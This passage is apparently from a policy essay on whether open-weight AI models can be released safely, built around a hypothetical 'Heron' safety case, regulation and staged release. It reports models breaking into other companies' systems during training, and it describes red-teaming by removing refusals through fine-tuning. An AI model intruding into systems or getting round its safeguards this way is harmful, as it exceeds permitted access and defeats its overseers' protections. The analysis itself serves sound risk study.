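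The claim covers modified copies as well as the original. It does not cover cyberattacks, which would need a separate safety case that filtering would support much less. The table lists the sub-claims and the company's rough estimate of the chance that each is false.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Chance it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the stages where such a group would need help | Two expert teams, working separately, listed 24 strategies between them | Both teams may have missed the same strategy | 5% |
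| Heron lacks the specialist knowledge, and neither removing its refusals nor ordinary fine-tuning supplies it | Filtered training data; scores no better than guessing; no recovery in 300 varied fine-tuning runs | Heron might infer what the filter removed | 5% |
| Heron still falls short after a group within the budget retrains it on specialist papers and adds a search tool | An outside team spent 1 million dollars; its best copy scored 41 on laboratory troubleshooting, against a danger threshold of 60 set beforehand | Attackers might be better at it | 10% |
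| A model scoring below 60 gives too little practical help to matter | 120 novices tried a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with the altered copy | The trial was small | 10% |
| New methods will not raise the score to 60 within 18 months | New methods added at most 9 points to older models over any 18-month period | A breakthrough could add more | 20% |

Comparing the two lists gives an estimate of how many strategies both teams missed. One team found 20 strategies and the other found 16, with 12 in common, so the first team found three-quarters of the second team's list. If it also found three-quarters of all the strategies, the total is about 27. The teams found 24 between them, so they missed about three. The real number could be higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

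Filtering supports only part of this case, because a group with $500,000 could afford specialist papers and the computing power to train on them. Against that group, the case depends on the outside team's failure to make Heron useful.

The novice trial was too small to show that the altered Heron gave little help. Of the 60 novices who used it, 6 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 60 who had only the web and existing models. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −9 to +12, so the results are consistent with Heron raising the success rate from 8 to 20 per cent. Narrowing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 700 people in each group.

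A real company might not get this far. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the best models, some of them open, scored within five points of the estimated score for human experts on one test of laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. If Heron did that well, the company would have to abandon its inability argument and show instead that Heron added nothing to what people could already download.

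### Adding up the doubts

All five sub-claims have to hold, so the case is weaker than any single row suggests. The chance that at least one is false is no lower than 20 per cent, the largest single figure, and no higher than 50 per cent, the sum of all five. If the errors are independent, the chance is

$$1 - 0.95^2 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.42$$

This isn't the probability of an attack, because a sub-claim could be false without anyone trying to exploit it. But a company that called its case "strong" because each sub-claim was at least 80 per cent likely would mislead its readers and possibly itself.

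The usual remedy is to support a sub-claim with several independent arguments. If one argument has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and another has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that both are wrong is only 6 per cent. Developers who host their models can often do this by combining trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Developers of open models have fewer safeguards, and a single round of fine-tuning can defeat several of them together. Multiplying the probabilities would then greatly exaggerate the protection.

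### What would defeat the case

The weakest part of Heron's case is the claim about the next 18 months. The best altered copy scored 41. Adding 3 points for statistical error, 5 for what the outside team may have missed and 9 for future methods gives 58, only 2 points below the threshold. One unusually good new training method could raise the score to the threshold.

The safety case would fail if anyone altered Heron for less than $500,000 and the altered copy scored 60 or more on the troubleshooting test. The company would then have to withdraw its claim, unless it could show that a model available on the release date would have given the same group as much help. It should publish this condition with the weights, so that outsiders know what to look for and the company can't redefine success afterwards.

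Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors revoke a system's certificate when new evidence invalidates its safety case, and Feakins and colleagues expect engineers to maintain the case until they take the system out of service. Heron's company could only stop vouching for the copies and warn DNA suppliers and health authorities.

### Who has to prove what

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep the risks acceptably low. Regulators would set the risk categories and the limits. The paper's examples include a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. Developers could offer evidence from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the company's security, safety culture and emergency preparation.

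The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer can then publish a poorly understood model if critics have to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe. Supporters like the proposal because it would keep such models private. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the proposal as a shift from finding failures afterwards to proving safety with evidence, and suggests that businesses adopting a model would have less to prove themselves.

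It makes sense for developers to bear the burden because they know how they trained the model and can pay for tests before anyone else has it. Openness weakens the first reason, since outsiders can examine the weights too, but only after release. Because release can't be undone, the case for asking developers to provide evidence beforehand is stronger.

The most serious objection is that developers may have no way to meet the standard. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety, yet concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If nobody can meet the requirement, it is in effect a ban, and supporters who think a ban is right for the most dangerous systems should defend it as one.

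Wasil and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate such a figure from the failure rates of parts. If a pump and its independent backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. Language models have no comparable parts, and an attacker looks for the combination that fails.

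The company in the Heron example couldn't show that its risk is below 1 in 100,000. Suppose it takes the highest estimate, a 50 per cent chance that its safety case contains a false sub-claim. It would then have to show that, if a sub-claim were false, the chance of an attack that Heron made possible would be below 1 in 50,000. Estimates of the number of possible attackers, their motives and their competence can't give a figure that precise. A regulator could use the limit to express how cautious it wants developers to be, but it couldn't check compliance by calculation.

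Safety cases may also encourage one-sided reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Clymer and colleagues propose that an outside team write a risk case against the model, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them. But the problem Haddon-Cave saw remains, and paying someone to challenge the safety argument seems worthwhile even if the result isn't called a risk case.

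### What companies have promised

At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic made the strictest promise in this area in 2023, when it pledged not to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while its competitors went ahead.

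Anthropic keeps its weights private and can monitor its users, so it has more ways to honour such a guarantee than an open developer. Its decision shows the risk of making promises years before anyone knows what the models can do. It doesn't prove the guarantee was technically impossible, because Kaplan's reason was largely about competition.

Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to contain the pledge, a "voluntary framework". Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but anyone relying on the policy has to check which version applies.

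Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

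OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company uses containment, monitoring and other safeguards between training and release.

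OpenAI's September guidelines include a version of Haddon-Cave's risk case. As Bu reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a different team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

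An open developer could easily copy the dissent and the vetoes. The other measures, including sandboxes, tamper-proof records and alarms that pause training when nobody responds in time, apply mainly to models that OpenAI still controls.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its duties. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. These duties are about transparency, and an open developer can easily meet them.

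The exemption ends if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. This is closer to requiring care than requiring a guarantee, because the developer doesn't have to show that the remaining risk is zero or below a fixed number.

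Open developers can do the testing, but some of the other duties are poorly suited to them. They can report only the incidents they hear about, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, recognises that released models are hard to monitor. The Code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who build on their models.

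Modified copies are a weak point in the EU's rules. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat somebody who modifies a model as a provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it doesn't take on those duties under this rule.

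The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act also allows the Commission to order a recall, but developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

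### What American law requires

Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed its much narrower successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer therefore has to explain how it judges whether a model is safe enough, but the state doesn't set the threshold.

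The law covers open release because it defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Open developers can comply because the plan has to cover security only for unreleased weights, and the 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident starts when the developer discovers the incident.

SB 53 also limits a favourite argument of open developers, that the information their models provide is already available. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook under this exception, but not somebody else's chatbot. If the law applied to Heron's company, its comparison with other downloadable models might support its top claim without removing the risk from its legal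 duties.

A developer that guaranteed its model's safety would be taking a legal risk. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption would probably cover a careful safety case that turned out to be wrong, but it might not cover an unsupported promise that a model was "completely safe."

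New York's RAISE Act took a similar path to California's law. The legislature's June 2025 version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

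A developer can write one plan for several governments. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework treats the "catastrophic" risks in California's law and the "systemic" risks in the EU's code together. Such a document can make inspection easier, but a regulator still has to find out whether the developer follows it.

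A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls the episode a "White House shutdown". A Lawfare article of October 2026 on the questions the framework leaves open concludes that it amounts to licensing in practice.

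An open developer could give officials a model 30 days before publishing it, much as Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. But officials would have to raise any objection during that time, because they couldn't do to a published model what they did to Anthropic's. Developers also can't plan for a standard they haven't seen. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

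| Measure | What it demands | Does it demand a guarantee? | Can open developers comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, exempt open-source models | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Testing, and measures to reduce the risks | No | Mostly, though they can't track or recall copies |
| California's SB 53 | A published plan that the developer follows, and reports on models and incidents | No | Yes, for incidents they discover |
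| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published plan and incident reports | No | Yes, for incidents they learn about |
| US framework of June 2026 | Government access before release, officially voluntary | No | Yes, if objections come before publication |

These rules also have limited reach over the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models. A state attorney general would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no American business. China's 2023 measures apply to open and closed models alike, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and user rights, and less with the particular problems of advanced AI.

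Heron's safety case goes far beyond what these laws would require of the company that wrote it. Heron was trained with $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the thresholds in California and New York and the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the company offered Heron in Europe under a suitable licence, it would normally have to provide only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. None of these laws would require it to run the million-dollar attack or the novices' trial, or to publish the condition under which it would admit that it was wrong.

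## How to weigh demands for guarantees against openness

Even a careful safety case leaves a good deal of doubt, so the decision to publish a model can't be based on its risk alone. Keeping the weights private also has drawbacks for researchers, small companies and anyone who would rather not depend on a few large firms. How much evidence to demand depends partly on how serious those drawbacks are.

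### Control or access

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, written a year before his essays on SB 1047, Howard (2023) replied to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models. He argued that the only way to make sure people can't misuse a general-purpose model is to deny them direct use of it and offer a restricted service instead.

Howard thinks limiting the full model to a few people would be more dangerous than open access. He expects that those people would have far more power than everyone else, and that others would try to steal the weights or spend about 100 million dollars training their own, so the strongest technology would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous. He would rather regulate risky uses, such as in medicine, and protect sensitive equipment, such as DNA printers. In a June 2026 comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that anyone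 who wants to slow AI down should stop the leading lab from using its best model for AI research and let everyone else have the model.

Developers don't always have to choose between control and access, since they can publish a weak model and still support a limited promise about its safety. Even so, if AI becomes extremely powerful, it is dangerous for a few companies to decide who may use it, whether or not they can guarantee its safety. Customers of a closed provider can also lose access to a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

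But publishing weights spreads power less evenly than Howard suggests. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. The company that trained a model also decides whether to publish the next one. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that open weights are not the "panacea" for democratising AI their supporters describe. Open weights free people from depending on a provider for existing models, but they don't give the public the means to train new ones.

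Demands for evidence can concentrate power too, because a large company can afford a million-dollar test like the one in Heron's safety case and a university can't. That is a good reason to exempt weak models from such tests, but not strong ones.

### The letters of July 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 made this a public dispute. PPC Land, citing Axios, describes several attempts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese open models. One proposal would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared it would stifle innovation blocked the proposal.

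On 24 July, a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They accept that a developer loses control of released weights, but say that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company. Closed models can also fail or leak, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

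The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would require critics to prove harm, which they could do only after somebody had been hurt. That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but poor for a model that could help cause a pandemic.

Anthropic didn't sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals.

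Amodei wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He also wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

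He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He disputes their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing has no pass mark. He doesn't say whether developers would only have to publish the scores, would be forbidden to release a model that does badly, or would face something in between. The signatories could probably accept a requirement to publish scores. The campaign for open weights has continued, and Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had joined it.

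### Monitoring instead of restricting

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, compared restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out later.

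NTIA's *Recommendations* describe a monitoring process in which officials would choose a warning sign, a threshold and possible responses for each risk in advance. They would pay particular attention to closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open ones later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during it, because it may be impossible to remove an ability completely once it has appeared in an open model. The government should consider acting when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit.

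NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights became widely available.

Since then, the UK AI Security Institute has measured the runway in cybersecurity at only four to seven months. CAISI now tests leading open models, and its findings on GLM-5.3 are the kind of warning sign NTIA had in mind. Yet the White House's new framework for testing models before release exempts open models, according to three people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The exemption covers American companies' models, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). Exempt models may face review later if their abilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*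 (2026), but a review after publication can't bring the weights back. The government has followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open models, but has done only part of the preparation that was supposed to make this safe.

### Is marginal risk the right test?

Bengio and colleagues reported a consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. This approach assumes that attackers gain nothing from help they can already get, that someone can measure how much risk a new model adds, and that the total risk stays acceptable if each addition is small.

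Attackers gain nothing from help they already have, but the same reasoning applies to everyone else. If a new model adds no risk because people can already download one just as capable, it probably doesn't add much benefit either. A developer can't fairly compare the marginal risk of a release with the total benefit of open models.

The risk that open models add is difficult to measure. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was too limited to establish how much open models added to the risks of cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as calling this measurement "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do. Comparisons have since improved, as with gpt-oss and Inkling, but they still cover test scores rather than harms.

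Because small additions to risk accumulate, a government also has to decide how much total danger the public should bear. Tse and colleagues suggest comparing the danger with what society can absorb, so a model might be unacceptable until DNA suppliers screen their customers properly. This is sensible, but people in every country can download the weights, and a pandemic can start wherever defences are weakest.

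### Does irreversible release justify a higher standard of proof?

Publication is irreversible. Demanding more evidence for that reason also assumes that waiting keeps the choice open and that the developer will learn something in the meantime.

A company that waits can still publish its model later, but it can't make a public model private again. Delay can also have permanent effects, though. Howard fears that rules that centralise power might be impossible to undo. This is a serious objection to a permanent licensing system, but a much weaker one to holding back a single model for six months.

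A six-month delay would only postpone the decision unless the developer used the time to run tests, such as worst-case testing, whose results could change it.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much stricter the standard should be for open models than for hosted ones. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm at a steady rate for 24 months, but a company hosting it would notice and shut it down after one. The hosted model would do a twenty-fourth of the damage, so if the benefits were the same, the host could accept a chance of danger 24 times as high as an open developer could. The host has no such advantage if it never notices the harm, or if all the harm comes from one attack in the first month.

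Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give another reason to ask more of open developers. The developers' evidence has to cover modified copies, which nobody is required to test before use. Both arguments support a higher standard when the possible harm is severe, but not for a small translation model, since even its worst modified copy could do little damage.

### Does broad access help defenders more?

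The signatories have a strong argument in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, and once users have installed a fix, it protects them from every attacker who would have used that flaw. Software companies can also search their own code before they release it.

It's less clear that defenders need the weights, since Project Glasswing relied on a closed model. Thinking Machines offers better evidence that defenders benefit from customising models. It cites the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, which fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. A provider could allow much of this customisation on its own machines, but defenders would then depend on the provider.

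Timing probably matters more than the number of attackers and defenders. If everyone gets a new model on the same day, attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit. Defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it, and some old equipment will never receive it. Broad access could therefore help attackers more in the first weeks and defenders more in the long run. Giving defenders access first would reduce the early danger.

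Amodei expects biology to be worse. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, make it and give it to hundreds of millions of others. He presents this as a worry that tests should settle, and no experiment has directly measured the balance between attack and defence.

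Most defenders in biology don't need a model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous. DNA suppliers can screen orders and hospitals can stockpile masks without one. Some vaccine researchers do need that knowledge, but they are few enough that a developer could check who they are.

The demand for evidence should therefore differ between the two fields. In biology, attackers probably have the advantage, and developers can filter much of the specialist knowledge out of the training data, so a strict demand is easier to justify and to meet. In cybersecurity, defenders gain more from access, and developers can't remove hacking skills without making the model worse at programming. An equally strict demand there would deprive legitimate users of much more and might prevent less harm.

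### Holding closed models to the same standard

Closed developers can't guarantee safety either. Thieves can copy their weights, and users find ways around their filters. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the provider's own fine-tuning service. Models can even do damage before release. Xinhua notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Anyone who demands an absolute guarantee would have to reject closed models as well.

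Private and published models still differ in how much risk they carry. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody steals a private model's weights. If theft were the only danger and did as much harm as publication, keeping the model private would avoid 90 per cent of the expected harm. A theft might do less harm than publication, because a thief has good reasons not to share the weights. It might also do more, because a government willing to steal a model could be more dangerous than almost anyone who would download it.

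A fair rule would specify the harm and require every developer to provide evidence that it is unlikely. Closed developers would have to account for theft, misuse and accidents, and open developers for modified copies. Open developers would find this harder because they have fewer defences left after release, but the rule would still be fair. The current double standard in Washington seems to favour open developers, since the White House framework covers leading closed models and exempts American open ones. Özcan and colleagues had warned of the same imbalance under the EU AI Act.

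### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company already hosts a capable model and has to decide whether to publish the weights. The figures here are invented. Publication would bring society 100 million dollars in extra benefits over the next two years. If the model is dangerous, publication would also cause 5 billion dollars in harm. The company puts the probability that the model is dangerous at $p$.

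It can publish now, never publish, or wait six months while vetted outsiders test the model and defenders work with it. Waiting gives up a quarter of the benefits. If the model is dangerous, the trial reveals this 60 per cent of the time. If the model is safe, the trial raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. The company publishes after the trial only if there is no alarm. The expected values are

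$$V_{\text{now}} = 100 - 5{,}000p$$

$$V_{\text{staged}} = 0.9 \times 75\,(1-p) + 0.4\,p\,(75 - 5{,}000)$$

Never publishing counts as zero, because the hosted service continues in every case. To keep the example simple, hosting causes no harm.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Staged release | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **75** | 57 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | **27** | 0 |
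| 5% | −150 | −34 | **0** |

The company should publish now if $p$ is below about 1.1 per cent, wait for the trial if it is between about 1.1 and 3.3 per cent, and never publish if it is higher. People who agree about everything except whether the danger is 1 or 4 per cent will therefore recommend opposite policies, and both could be reasoning correctly.

At a starting probability of 5 per cent, a clean trial lowers the probability of danger to 2.3 per cent, but the benefits remaining by then would justify publication only below 1.5 per cent. A trial that caught 90 per cent of dangerous models would change the answer, making staged release worth 40 at a starting probability of 5 per cent and 56 at 2 per cent. If the trial caught only 10 per cent, no more than its rate of false alarms, staged release would be worth −23 at 2 per cent, worse than either alternative.

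Waiting can also be worthwhile even if the company learns nothing about its model. Suppose defenders use the six months to halve the possible harm. At 2 per cent, publishing after the delay would be worth 75 − 50, or 25, even without a trial.

The size of the harm matters just as much. If the harm were 1 trillion dollars, as in a severe pandemic, publishing now would make sense only if $p$ were below 1 in 10,000. Staged release would raise that limit to about 1 in 6,000. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities for a capable language model, so the company would need a convincing argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

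*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyses a much more detailed version of this choice. Under its main assumptions, giving defenders a 1.72-year head start does slightly better than publishing weights with safeguards, and publishing with minimal restrictions does worst. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent, giving defenders a head start in 31 per cent, keeping access controlled in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent.

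Those results are less favourable to open release than they look, because fine-tuning can remove most current safeguards. If attackers can do this cheaply, publishing with safeguards starts to resemble publishing without them. The model also shows that a selected group of defenders is a good substitute for broad access only if its members resemble the organisations at risk, so a head start for a dozen large software companies might do little to protect a small hospital.

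### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access to its future models, always choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. It describes several kinds of access but hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one to the next, or what should make it stop. The last column lists some possible requirements.

| Access | What it makes possible | What the developer should establish before going further |
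|---|---|---|
| Hosted use by selected defenders | Finding and fixing flaws early | Users have installed fixes for the most serious flaws |
| Hosted fine-tuning by vetted defenders | Building tools that detect attacks | The tools work against attacks that use this model |
| Study of the model's internals by vetted researchers | Finding out what it can do without refusals | Independent teams with a stated budget failed to make it dangerous |
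| Monitored use by the public | Seeing what kinds of misuse people attempt | The blocked requests would not have given much real help |
| Open weights | Unrestricted use and modification | Nothing, because there is no further stage |

The stages of release provide different kinds of evidence. Researchers who can alter the model can test whether it would be dangerous if an attacker had it, which is the most important question in deciding whether to publish the weights. Monitored public use reveals much less about serious attackers, who may avoid a service that keeps records and wait for the weights.

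Thinking Machines also wants to know whether the outside world is ready, but it hasn't explained how to measure this. In cybersecurity, a good first measure would be the share of vulnerable machines that have received a fix. In biology, testers could send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many the suppliers question. A developer should set the required figures before the trial begins, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds.

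The stages also need to last long enough for users to install fixes. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 gave them little time. The head start of 1.72 years in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* is about 45 times as long, and few companies would voluntarily wait that long while competitors kept releasing new models.

### Opening models by tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, would base access on what each model can do. Most models could stay open. A more dangerous model with clear scientific value might be downloadable only by approved researchers, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can't get the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

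Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to test models against specific threats and set the thresholds, perhaps using safety cases. Common standards would address the lack of comparable tests. In 2025, for example, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published a model that did better on general benchmarks. Nobody had applied the same test to both, and general benchmarks don't show whether DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous.

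The proposal doesn't give the thresholds, though almost every decision would depend on them. Toh and Jain offer more detailed rules for a similar system run by regulators. A model would go in the highest tier called for by its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose. If its safeguards didn't survive hostile fine-tuning, it would get the narrowest access within its tier or move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. Hossain and colleagues found an attack that worked on every model they tested, so this rule could restrict nearly all models, including many too weak to do much harm. A better rule would depend on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone.

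Restricted downloads also give researchers the weights, which hosted access does not, so a single approved researcher can turn a restricted release into an open one by leaking them. The developer should therefore have nearly as much evidence of safety before giving copies to 1,000 researchers as it would need to publish the model.

### If another developer publishes anyway

Both proposals work best when other developers also wait, which they may not do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, recall that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more testing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Hedlin argues that if American companies held back, more dangerous Chinese models would fill the gap. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that build safer open models.

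Safer open models would help honest users, but dangerous models would remain available to attackers, who can choose whichever helps them most. Hedlin's stronger argument is that American researchers could share methods for making models safer, including with China.

The invented example shows how much a competitor's plans should matter. Let $q$ be the probability that somebody else is about to publish an equally capable model whatever this company does. If so, this company's release adds no harm, and it adds only 20 in benefits because users already have an alternative. The value of publishing now becomes

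$$20q + (1-q)(100 - 5{,}000p)$$

If the chance of danger is 4 per cent, the company must be more than 83 per cent sure that the other model is coming for publishing to be better than never publishing. At 10 per cent, it must be more than 95 per cent sure. A general feeling that somebody will release one eventually doesn't justify that much confidence, though a competitor's announced release date might.

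The reasoning can also go wrong when several companies use it. If two companies are each 85 per cent sure that the other will publish, both could publish a model with a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous, although neither would have done so alone. A shared rule would prevent this, which is why Amodei wants testing to include China.

Governments have few good ways to impose such a rule on foreign developers. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The controls have to take effect before a model is published, for example by limiting the supply of advanced chips, because afterwards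 there is no export left to block.

A staged release can be worthwhile even if a competitor is about to publish. The company may not have time to learn much about its own model, but attackers won't be able to exploit the flaws that defenders fix in the meantime, even with the competitor's model. A company that expects a similar model to appear in ten weeks should give defenders access today.
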